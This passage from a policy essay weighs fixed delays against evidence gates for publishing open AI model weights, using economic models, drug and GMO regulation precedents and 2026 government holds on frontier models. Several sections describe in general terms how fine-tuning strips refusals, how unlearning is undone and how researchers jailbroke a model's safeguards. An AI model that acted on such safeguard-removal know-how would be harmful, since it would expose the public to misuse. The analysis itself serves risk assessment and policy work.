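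The possible remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Fines could still penalize a developer after it had published weights, at least if it had assets within the court's reach, and the threat of them might deter a reckless release. A ban would affect only the developer's next model. Restrictions on a model whose weights were already public would do little beyond shutting down the developer's own paid service and perhaps some copies in data centers.

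Timing is a bigger problem, because the framework doesn't make developers wait for the independent evaluator before they publish a model's weights. A developer must issue a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, when it deploys the model, so it could post the card and the weights on the same morning. But the evaluator reviews the developer's latest general risk report, which may be up to six months old. The test for danger also fits open models badly, because it counts safeguards that users of the weights can remove.

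Anthropic wrote the framework for frontier models generally, most of which are closed. To use it as a gate for releasing weights, a legislature would have to require the evaluation before publication and have the evaluator test the model with its safeguards off. The legislature would also have to reconsider the thresholds, since a developer below the financial thresholds could publish an equally capable model without review.

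### What waiting is worth

The usual argument for a gate is that publication is irreversible and withholding isn't. Economists worked out the logic of such choices in the 1970s by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that waits can still build the road later, but it can't get the old forest back once it has built the road.

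Suppose the government doesn't know how valuable the forest is. It could compare its average estimate with the benefits of the road and choose the larger. Henry proved that officials who reason this way make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they ignore the chance that they will know more next year. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the standard measure of what they are missing: the expected value of waiting and then choosing, minus the value of the better choice available today. Henry's result is firmest for all-or-nothing decisions, and publishing a particular set of weights is close to one.

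The argument doesn't justify waiting in every case. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it did, since irreversibility counts against an action but the benefits can still outweigh it. The essential condition, according to the OECD chapter, is that someone can resolve the uncertainty; otherwise, delay gains nothing.

Under a pure fixed delay, the release decision can't depend on new information, so even useful information is worth little. Option value therefore supports an evidence gate, or a fixed delay that somebody can extend when bad news arrives. The time that a delay gives defenders is a separate benefit.

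How people get the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish what people can learn without going ahead from what they can learn only by going ahead. A biologist can study a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. When people can learn only by going ahead, the case for taking at least some of the irreversible action is stronger.

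Model weights involve both kinds of learning. Before publication, testers with full access can fine-tune a model and measure what an attacker could get out of it, and paying customers will expose some of its weaknesses. But nobody can foresee everything that thousands of strangers will build with the files. Releasing a smaller version first, as with GPT-2, is the equivalent of drilling a test well, though the smaller version may lack the ability that worries people.

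Waiting can do lasting harm too. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that postpones climate action avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming. For open weights, the comparable danger is that users settle on someone else's models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that developers around the world choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular and impossible to plan around. The institute proposes giving American labs an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

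### Nobody can prove that a downloadable model is safe

A developer can show that a model refuses dangerous requests on the day of release, but not what it will do after other people have retrained it, merged it with another model or connected it to new tools. Testing reveals some of what an attacker could achieve, but somebody may find a better method next month. A gate that demands proof of safety against every later modification is in effect a ban on releasing capable models, because none can pass it.

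Research supports this objection, and not only for refusal training. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead. Others have defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the original training data works better, though a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows how effective any of these safeguards will ultimately be.

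The best reply is to ask for evidence a developer can produce. The law can require the developer to consider a realistic attacker instead of every possible one, and to compare what that attacker could do with the released weights and without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technology.

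OpenAI used this comparison before it published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. The fine-tuned model almost never refused requests. In biology, it still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and only slightly above the best open models overall. On outside tests, it averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had not fine-tuned the rival models similarly, so they probably overstated the gap. OpenAI took these results as one reason to release the model.

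The added-risk standard is weak because each release changes the baseline for the next. CFG's researchers complain in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured its model against "a moving target", under its own rules and without outside oversight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open releases a slippery slope. If the standard lets each new model be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single increase looks alarming.

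The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk, then judging marginal risk against it. OpenAI did something similar, because it had already rated o3 below its own threshold for high risk. But a fixed limit is awkward if foreign models have already pushed the risk past it, because refusing to approve a domestic model that adds no further risk then protects nobody.

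The regulator could avoid this by leaving its own approvals out of the comparison. It would count models that others had published without its permission, since it can't undo those, but it could never use its own past approvals to justify a riskier one. This would stop a single country from steadily raising the risk by itself, though two countries could still do so together if each counted the other's releases. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's participation.

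The gate's strictness also depends on which model the regulator uses for comparison. Open models currently trail closed ones by several months, so nearly every new open model would pass if compared with the best closed model. That standard is too lenient, because a company can monitor and withdraw a closed model. The best open model is a better comparison. Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a gate using this comparison could probably have allowed the release of Ergo immediately instead of after 90 days. The regulator would need tests of dangerous abilities, though, and not just a general index.

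### A worked comparison

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings society 8 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication also adds 100 units of harm, on the same scale, to what people could do already. Waiting six months reduces the benefit to 6 and the added harm to 50, because defenders use the time to prepare.

- Publish now: 8 − 0.1 × 100 = **−2**
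- Publish after six months: 6 − 0.1 × 50 = **1**
- Never publish: **0**

The fixed delay is the best of the three. Now let a regulator spend the same six months testing and then either approve the model or refuse it for good. It approves a share *s* of safe models and a share *f* of dangerous ones. A safe model that comes out after six months is worth 6, and a dangerous one is worth 6 − 50 = −44. Since 90% of models are safe, the expected value of the gate is:

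**0.9 × 6 × s − 0.1 × 44 × f = 5.4s − 4.4f**

| Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Value of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.4 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.1 |
| 15% | 0% | 0.8 |

A regulator who approves everything after six months gets 5.4 − 4.4 = 1, the same as the fixed delay. A perfect regulator gets 5.4, so the information from testing can add at most 4.4. A regulator who tosses a coin gets 0.5, which is worse than the fixed delay. These figures illustrate the economists' condition that a gate is worth having only if the tests can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

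A regulator doesn't have to be very good at telling safe models from dangerous ones for a gate to beat a fixed delay. If the regulator never approves a dangerous model, it only has to approve more than 1/5.4, or about 19%, of the safe ones. If it mistakenly approves a fifth of the dangerous models, it has to approve about 35% of the safe ones. These thresholds are low because one dangerous release does so much more harm than a safe release does good.

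The same numbers determine how much proof the regulator should demand. After six months, publication is worth 6 minus 50 times the chance that the model is dangerous, so the regulator should approve whenever it puts that chance below 12%. If the law required the regulator to be 99% sure of safety, it would refuse many models that were worth releasing. Some of those models would be safe, so *s* would fall.

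Nobody has measured *s* or *f* for a review of model weights. A regulator may discover that it approved a dangerous model when the model causes harm, but it gets no such evidence when it wrongly refuses a safe one, because that model is never released. Any estimate of *s* will therefore be less reliable than it looks in the formula.

The result depends heavily on how much harm the wait alone prevents. The next table varies only that amount and assumes that the regulator approves no dangerous models.

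| Harm prevented by six months' wait | Value of fixed delay | Safe models the gate must pass to do better |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | Any share, even zero |
| Half | 1 | More than 19% |
| Nine-tenths | 5 | More than 93% |

The bottom row is like a software flaw that companies can fix within a few months. Once most computers have the update, publication does little damage, so a fixed delay works better than a regulator who refuses even one safe model in ten. The top row is closer to a biological threat against which a vaccine would take years. In that case, a fixed delay is worse than publishing immediately, because it deprives users of a quarter of the value and protects nobody, while refusing every model at least does no harm.

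## What a known date is worth to developers

The previous comparison assumed that both rules delay release by exactly six months, but a real regulator might answer in one month or in eleven. This uncertainty can benefit a developer if nobody has to prepare in advance and the regulator rarely refuses. Supporters of fixed delays often count it as a disadvantage in itself, which is only partly right.

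### The date, the standard and the answer

A company that asks for predictable rules may want to know when it can publish its model weights, what it has to prove, or that it will eventually get an answer. A law can provide one of these without the others.

| What the developer knows | Fixed delay | Evidence gate |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Yes, once the clock starts | No, though a deadline for the regulator helps |
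| The standard | There is none to meet | Only if the regulator publishes a precise one |
| That an answer will come | Yes, the bar lifts by itself | Only if the law has a default on silence |

A published standard can partly make up for an unknown date, because the developer can run the regulator's tests on its own model months before launch and fix or drop the model if it would fail. If the standard is vague, the developer can't tell in advance whether its model will pass, even when the regulator has a firm deadline.

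Medical devices offer some evidence on what a clear standard is worth. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk device spent about 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later entrants. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay, but approval times fell markedly when the regulator published objective guidelines. Stern estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market, and small firms were less likely to go first. Frontier AI developers would often resemble these first entrants, because a model with new abilities raises questions that no regulator has settled.

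### Ball's closing window

Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, argued in June 2026 that delay is unusually expensive for AI companies (*35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, quoted in Willison 2026). Frontier models cost an enormous amount to train, and developers earn back a significant part of that cost in the few months after broad release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. So "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a developer can recover its costs. Ball adds that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption of a worldwide market, and that nobody would build them to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

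Ball has an interest in the matter, since he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to build a policy team at the company. But outside estimates support the idea of a short window. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion during the 127 days in 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

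Two billion dollars over 18 weeks is about $110 million a week, but a week's delay would probably have cost OpenAI less than that. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's products, and many customers would have kept paying for the older ones.

Ball's argument also assumes that competitors keep to their own schedules. If every developer has to wait 90 days, each model's successor also arrives 90 days late, so the window opens later but stays the same length. The developer still has to pay staff and lenders for the extra three months. The window gets shorter only if some rivals, such as those abroad, don't have to wait.

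More importantly, Ball was objecting to limits on who could use a model at all, whereas a hold on weights lets the developer sell access through its own service from the first day. OpenAI could have earned the same $2 billion from GPT-5 under such a law, since it never published the model's weights.

### Developers who give the weights away

A delay can benefit a developer that publishes a model's weights and also earns money by hosting the model. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, reports an Epoch AI analysis of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. On August 26, 2026, Z.ai published the weights and began selling access on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies can offer the same model. It had 12 competitors after a day and 26 by September 15, eight of them cheaper. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's own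 daily volume fell by 70%.

Under a 90-day delay, Z.ai would have had the model to itself for those 90 days. The company could have waited voluntarily, and its choice suggests that it wanted something other than hosting revenue. OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who downloaded the weights and ran them privately. Still, the money at stake is large, since by the same analysis only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

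A developer without enough computing power to meet demand gains less from having no competition. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 17 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it couldn't meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on July 27. Other companies could then serve the customers it had been turning away, and Moonshot hoped to collect a share of their revenue. Its license requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, and 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earned from K3. Goldman Sachs predicts that other Chinese developers could charge cloud platforms too, according to Dina (2026) in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. A delay would postpone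 all these fees, which may be hard to collect anyway because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

For companies that sell chips or cloud computing, a free model can increase demand for their main product. If its release is delayed, customers who want to run the model on their own or rented machines must wait, but those content with the developer's service can still use that, and it also needs chips. These companies lose some sales for a few months, but they have other products to sell.

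The value of reputation is harder to estimate, but investors seem to pay for it. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium Group's estimates of company valuations as multiples of annual recurring revenue: 163 for DeepSeek and 50 for Moonshot, against 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's revenue is about twice as high, which would halve its multiple but still leave it far above the American ones. Investors are evidently betting on growth as well as reputation. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August DeepSeek was trying to raise $7.4 billion. A company raising money would want to release its best model before it meets investors.

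Delay also matters to a developer that hopes others will build on its work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. If a delay applies in only one country, programmers may start building on a foreign model during the wait and never switch to the delayed one. Ball's argument therefore applies to these developers too, although they lose users rather than sales.

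### How fast a model loses value

Epoch AI has tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). That price fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. The paper suggests this may be because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up, which is similar to what Ball describes. At the initial rate, customers could buy the same performance for about a third of the original price after a 90-day delay.

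A model's value to its developer probably falls more slowly than this, because the developer's running costs also fall and lower prices attract more customers. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for useful work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and a reader of their article pointed out that investors' money may be subsidizing today's prices. Other estimates are also lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The example below assumes that a model's value halves every six months, a fourfold fall each year.

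### Six months for certain, or one month or eleven

Write the value of publishing immediately as 100%. After *t* months, the share that remains is:

**value left = 2^(−t/6)**

A fixed six-month delay leaves 50% of the value. If a regulator is instead equally likely to approve the model after one month or after eleven, the average wait is still six months. Approval after one month leaves 89% of the value and approval after eleven leaves 28%, so the developer keeps about 59% on average, more than under the fixed delay.

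This happens because the model loses most of its value early. Publishing in month one instead of month six gains 39 percentage points of value, while waiting until month eleven loses only 22. Uncertainty about the date therefore raises the expected value in this case.

| Wait | Average value left |
|---|---|
| Six months for certain | 50% |
| One or eleven months | 59% |
| Three or eleven months | 49% |
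| One or eleven months, with a 15% chance of refusal | 50% |
| One or eleven months, with a 25% chance of refusal | 44% |

The advantage depends on the chance of a very quick approval, and disappears if that approval takes three months instead of one. A 15% chance that the regulator never approves the model also cancels it, since 85% of 59% is about 50%.

Developers and the public can therefore reasonably prefer different rules. In the earlier worked comparison, a regulator that never approved a dangerous model did more good than a fixed delay if it approved just over 19% of the safe ones. The developer of a safe model would want at least an 85% chance of approval.

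How the model's value declines also matters. Suppose a model keeps its full value for eight months and then becomes worthless because a better one replaces it. A fixed six-month delay loses none of that value, while an even chance of a one-month or an eleven-month delay loses half of it on average. Real models probably fall somewhere between this sudden drop and the smooth curve.

Some companies also can't rely on averages. A start-up with enough cash for nine months would survive the certain delay, but the gamble gives it an even chance of running out of money before it can publish. If it gets nothing in that case, the average falls to 45%.

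### Contracts signed before the answer

The calculation assumes that everybody can act the moment the weights come out, but people have to order servers, borrow money and hire staff beforehand. A known date helps most with this preparation.

Suppose a company wants to host the model but needs four months to get servers after ordering them. Under a six-month fixed delay, it orders in month two, starts serving customers in month six and keeps 50% of the value. Under the gate, if it waits for approval before ordering, it starts in month five or month fifteen and keeps an average of 37%. If it orders on the first day, it starts in month four or month eleven and keeps an average of 46%, but in the slower case it also pays for seven months of idle servers.

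The developer has less of this problem because it can sell access through its own servers during the hold. The loss falls mainly on organizations that were waiting for the files, such as independent hosts, firms that adapt models for a particular trade, and hospitals that can't send their records outside. A hospital has to buy machines, test the model and train its staff. The Manhattan Institute made a similar complaint about irregular American releases.

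Developers commit very large sums in advance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic does not publish its weights, but much of the Chinese industry does, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that capital spending on AI in China will reach $139 billion this year. Lenders want to know when the revenue that will repay them will begin. If part of that revenue depends on publishing weights, lenders can match repayments to a fixed release date. If a regulator must approve release, they have to allow for late approval or none, and will probably charge more.

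### An economic model that leaves out time

Economists and computer scientists have modeled how regulation affects openness, but not how it affects timing. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which fine-tunes it for a particular use. They first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public), and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

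When the generalist releases its model more openly, the specialist can improve it at lower cost but has to pay to run it. The generalist saves those running costs and may gain in reputation, but loses revenue from selling access. A regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open, and a generalist below it pays a penalty. The European Union's AI Act is similar in that it exempts some open-source models from its paperwork.

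Write ω for openness, δ for the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, and c for the cost of running the model. The specialist's best choice is then to improve the model by:

**ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2**

With c at 0.01, a fully open model improves by 0.495 on the paper's scale of performance. If the model is half open and the two sides split closed revenue equally, the improvement is 0.186. The improvement approaches zero as openness approaches zero.

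Without regulation, the generalist tends to keep a strong model closed, because it can earn plenty without the specialist's help. It opens weaker ones partway. The effect of regulation depends on how good the model already is:

- If the model is weak, a suitable threshold and penalty can leave both companies better off.
- If it is strong, regulation can at best move value from the generalist to the specialist, who then improves the model more.
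- If the threshold is too demanding for the penalty, the generalist stays closed and pays, and both companies lose.

If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the generalist withdraws the model altogether.

These results don't transfer directly to a law on staged release. The regulator in the game rewards openness, while a hold forbids it for a time. Nobody in the game waits, value doesn't decay over time, and Qiu and colleagues leave the timing of market entry to future work. They also leave out safety risks, which are the reason for a hold.

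Suppose the regulator might refuse approval, and the specialist must pay for its improvements, for example by collecting data and hiring engineers, before it knows whether the weights will be released. For a fully open model, its best investment is proportional to the chance of approval. With a 15% chance of refusal, it aims for a 15% smaller improvement, even if the regulator later approves the model. With a fixed delay, the specialist can plan for the full 0.495, as long as it trusts the developer to publish.

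### Who else can use the date

A release date set by law also helps attackers. If they know a model's weights will come out on August 30, they can rent computers, prepare the data for removing its refusals and choose their targets in advance. Suppose the delay is three months, defenders need nine months from the start of the delay, attackers need one month to prepare, and no rival publishes first. If the release is a surprise, attacks start after four months and defenders are exposed for five months. If the date is known, attacks start after three months and defenders are exposed for six.

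Defenders can also use the date to schedule software updates and extra staff. They probably benefit more than attackers do, because a hospital or power company takes longer to organize than a small group of criminals. Knowing the date also helps attackers little if removing the refusals takes only days. It would help more with an attack that needs months of practical preparation, such as one with a biological weapon.

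Competitors can also plan around the date. Within a day of Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3 Flash, 12 rival hosts were offering it. More might be ready on the first morning if they had three months' notice. That would be good for customers, but the developer's hosting revenue could collapse even faster once the delay ends.

A delay set by statute can also become outdated if AI progress speeds up. If a model's value halves every six months, the developer loses about 29% of it during a 90-day delay. If faster progress means the value halves every three months, the developer loses 50% during the same delay. The delay may also provide less protection, because rivals are likely to publish equally capable models sooner.

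Updating the delay each year, as suggested earlier, would limit this problem, but a company planning a data center three years ahead wouldn't know what delay would apply when the center opened. The legislature could reduce this uncertainty by setting a minimum and maximum delay in the statute, say 30 and 180 days.

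## How an evidence gate can become an indefinite ban

An evidence gate blocks release until the regulator is satisfied, however long that takes, whereas a legislature can cap a fixed delay at 180 days. If the regulator never approves a release, the gate becomes a de facto ban. This is hard to recognize in the first year, when a regulator that will never grant approval looks much like a careful one working through a difficult first case.

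### Telling a ban from a slow gate

Three questions help to separate the two:

- Has the regulator approved any model of the kind the gate was built for?
- When it refuses or postpones, does it give reasons that a developer can act on?
- Could some real applicant meet the standard?

A few refusals don't show that the gate has become a ban. If half of all applications deserve approval, a regulator that decides every case correctly will still refuse the first two a quarter of the time, and the first five about 3% of the time. Counting refusals misses developers who expected to be refused and never applied. Approval also has to come while the model is still worth publishing. If a model's value halves every six months, about 6% of it is left after two years.

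A developer can act on a finding that a fine-tuned copy of its model gave usable laboratory instructions in 30% of trials when the limit is 10%, but no one can act on a statement that more study is needed.

Before the law takes effect, the regulator can check whether the standard is attainable by applying it to models that are already public. If GPT-2 would fail, no useful model will ever pass. A gate that fails on all three questions is in effect a ban. If the regulator has approved nothing but gives good reasons and applies an attainable standard, the models may be dangerous.

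### Blame for approvals, silence about refusals

An official who approves a model that later helps someone build a weapon will face hearings and bad press. Refusing a harmless model will seldom bring complaints, because a hospital that would have used the model doesn't know what it missed.

In the earlier worked comparison, a regulator who fully weighed both harms and benefits would approve whenever the chance of danger was below 12%. Suppose the official takes all the blame for harm but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit. Under the same law and with the same evidence, the official then approves only when that chance is below 1.2%, which makes the gate ten times stricter.

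Economists argued about this bias in drug regulation. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had done patients more harm than good. New drugs had fallen from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70, and Peltzman found no clear drop in the share that were ineffective. He estimated that the net loss to patients was comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a gap that became known as the drug lag.

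Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that sales figures were a poor measure of whether a drug worked. Other countries were also producing fewer new drugs. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, regulation accounted for roughly a factor of two, which is a large effect but well short of the whole decline.

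The thalidomide case is a reason not to treat every delay as a failure. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company for more data until the birth defects became known abroad. The company must have seen her requests as obstruction.

The evidence that regulators are blamed more for approvals than for refusals is stronger than the evidence on how much harm this does in total. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too many to count. The pressure can reverse when the people harmed by a delay know that it is harming them. AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters in 1988, and the agency sped up access to drugs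 for fatal illnesses. Open-weight models also have organized supporters, including the large companies that signed the July open letter, so officials may hear more complaints about refusing to allow weight releases than they once did about refusing to approve drugs.

### More tests, too few testers and no answer

Better testing can also shut a gate, because each new test may catch a danger that older ones missed but will also wrongly fail some harmless models. Suppose every test wrongly fails 5% of safe models and the mistakes are independent. Then 60% of safe models would pass all of ten tests, but only 18% would pass all of 33, which is just below the share at which the gate in the worked comparison stopped being better than a fixed delay. The regulator has little reason to drop a test, since it would take the blame if that test turned out to matter. Treating a failed test as grounds for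 closer review instead of automatic refusal would partly solve the problem.

An official can also make a standard impossible to meet without rewriting it. A sensible statute wouldn't require proof that a model is safe against every later modification, but an official might effectively demand it by asking for another fine-tuning attack whenever the last one fails to produce anything dangerous.

An understaffed agency can produce a ban even if it approves every model it reviews. If it can review ten models a year and developers submit twelve, the backlog grows by two a year. After five years, a new applicant waits a year for review, and by then the model has lost three quarters of its value. If developers submit twenty a year, the wait grows that long in one year.

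The US government already relies on developers for staff when it tests their models. While it tested GPT-5.6 this summer, OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic has promised the government dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. A university group or small company that publishes weights can't offer either, so it may wait longest for approval.

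If the regulator never answers, the developer has nothing to appeal unless the law treats a missed deadline as a decision or lets the developer sue over the delay.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union had an evidence gate for genetically modified (GM) crops and foods, and by October 1998 it had approved at least ten products. It then approved no more under its two main laws for over five years, although no law had banned GM products and its own scientific committees had assessed many of the waiting ones favorably.

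The halt arose from the voting rules. According to the US account in the World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute report *European Communities* (2006), approval needed a qualified majority of member states, so a minority could block it. The country that first received an application to grow or sell a GM crop could also block it alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could override a blocked vote, but it stopped bringing final decisions forward.

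In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg made the blockade public. According to edie's *EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*, they declared that they would have new authorizations suspended until the EU adopted rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. A second group, including Germany and Sweden, said it would authorize nothing until someone showed that there was no adverse effect on health or the environment. No applicant could meet that condition if it were read literally.

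The Commission agreed that the rules needed work but objected to the halt. It said it had "a clear legal obligation" to process the applications under the existing law, BioWorld reported. It proposed labeling and tracing rules in July 2001 and asked ministers that October to lift the halt, but BioWorld reported that they refused. The Commission tried again after ministers approved the rules, but six countries blocked the attempt because the European Parliament had not yet passed the rules, according to Just Food.

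The five ministers had asked for adopted legislation from the start, so they weren't changing their terms by insisting on it. But the applicants could do nothing to bring it about. A seed company could run more trials or redesign its product, but neither would get the law passed, and the governments waiting for the law were also helping to write it.

The halt ended in 2004, after five years of argument, without an agreement. Ministers failed to decide on a type of sweet corn called Bt-11, so under the rules the decision passed to the Commission, which approved the corn that May. Beran (2005), in *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*, calls this lifting the moratorium "by a legal default".

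### What the WTO panel decided

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in May 2003. A trade treaty requires members to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", and no earlier WTO case had settled what that phrase meant.

The EU said that there had never been a general halt, that it had considered each application on its merits, and that the delays came from requests for more information. It argued that a delay is undue only if it can't be justified, and that regulators may ask for more evidence about a new and largely untested technology even if existing law didn't list that evidence. It also relied on an international agreement on trade in modified organisms, which gives regulators 270 days to decide but lets them extend the period to request more information (Howse and Horn 2009, *European Communities*).

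The United States replied that the EU had only denied that a general halt existed, and had never claimed that a scientific problem justified one. If there was no halt, the five years without an approval would have to be a coincidence. Before October 1998, the EU had dealt with scientific questions within its approval system, and it could have continued to do so.

The panel reported in September 2006. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the US Trade Representative's office, the panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, the month WTO members set up the panel. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products it examined. The moratorium was "general" because it covered every pending application and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it, according to a one-page case summary,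 *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

The panel treated the halt as a decision about procedure, so the treaty's requirements for scientific evidence and a risk assessment did not apply to it. The EU lost because of its delay, and the panel never had to decide whether GM crops were safe. The panel also declined to say whether the precautionary principle, which supports acting against serious risks before the science is certain, had become a general rule of international law. But it did not accept that unsettled science alone justified postponing a decision. A regulator that is unsure can refuse the product and reconsider later, or approve it for a limited time or with conditions.

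The ruling leaves a strict gate possible. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, noted that the ruling did not question the EU's right to assess risks before approval. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* interprets it as also leaving room for some moratoria. Howse and Horn think that when the panel ruled against separate national bans, it should have taken more account of shortcomings in the EU's original risk assessments. They also point out that the industry holds much of the information needed to judge its products and has an interest in playing down the risks. AI developers likewise hold much of the information needed to judge their models and have the same interest in playing down the risks.

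The case was a slow remedy. The panel's report came more than two years after the approval of Bt-11, and because approvals had resumed, the panel made no recommendation about the general halt. The EU then negotiated repeated extensions of the deadline for carrying out the rest of the ruling. The last extension, agreed with Canada and Argentina, ran to March 2009. Seed companies could still sell much the same product once approvals resumed, but a model whose value halves every six months would have kept only about a thousandth of it after five years.

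Approvals did not return to normal after the halt ended. Beran reports that in June 2005, 22 member states voted to keep eight national bans on products the EU had already approved. According to the legal scholars Weimer and Pisani, an insect-resistant corn known as 1507 went through six opinions from the EU's food safety authority and further administrative delay before an EU court ruled against the Commission.

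### Two American holds in the summer of 2026

The US government held back models from two companies this summer, and no statute set a deadline for either hold.

| 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both | |
| June 12 | Commerce Department requires an export license; Anthropic switches both off | |
| June 24 | | OpenAI tells staff that the government wants a staggered release |
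| June 26 | Government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 | Preview opens to a small group |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement | |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | |
| July 9 | | General launch |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations defending against cyberattacks. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for all users.

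The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. It later reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop all new frontier releases. The reasoning is sound, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the argument.

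The government had a case too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release publicly. If users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, Fable might carry much the same risk.

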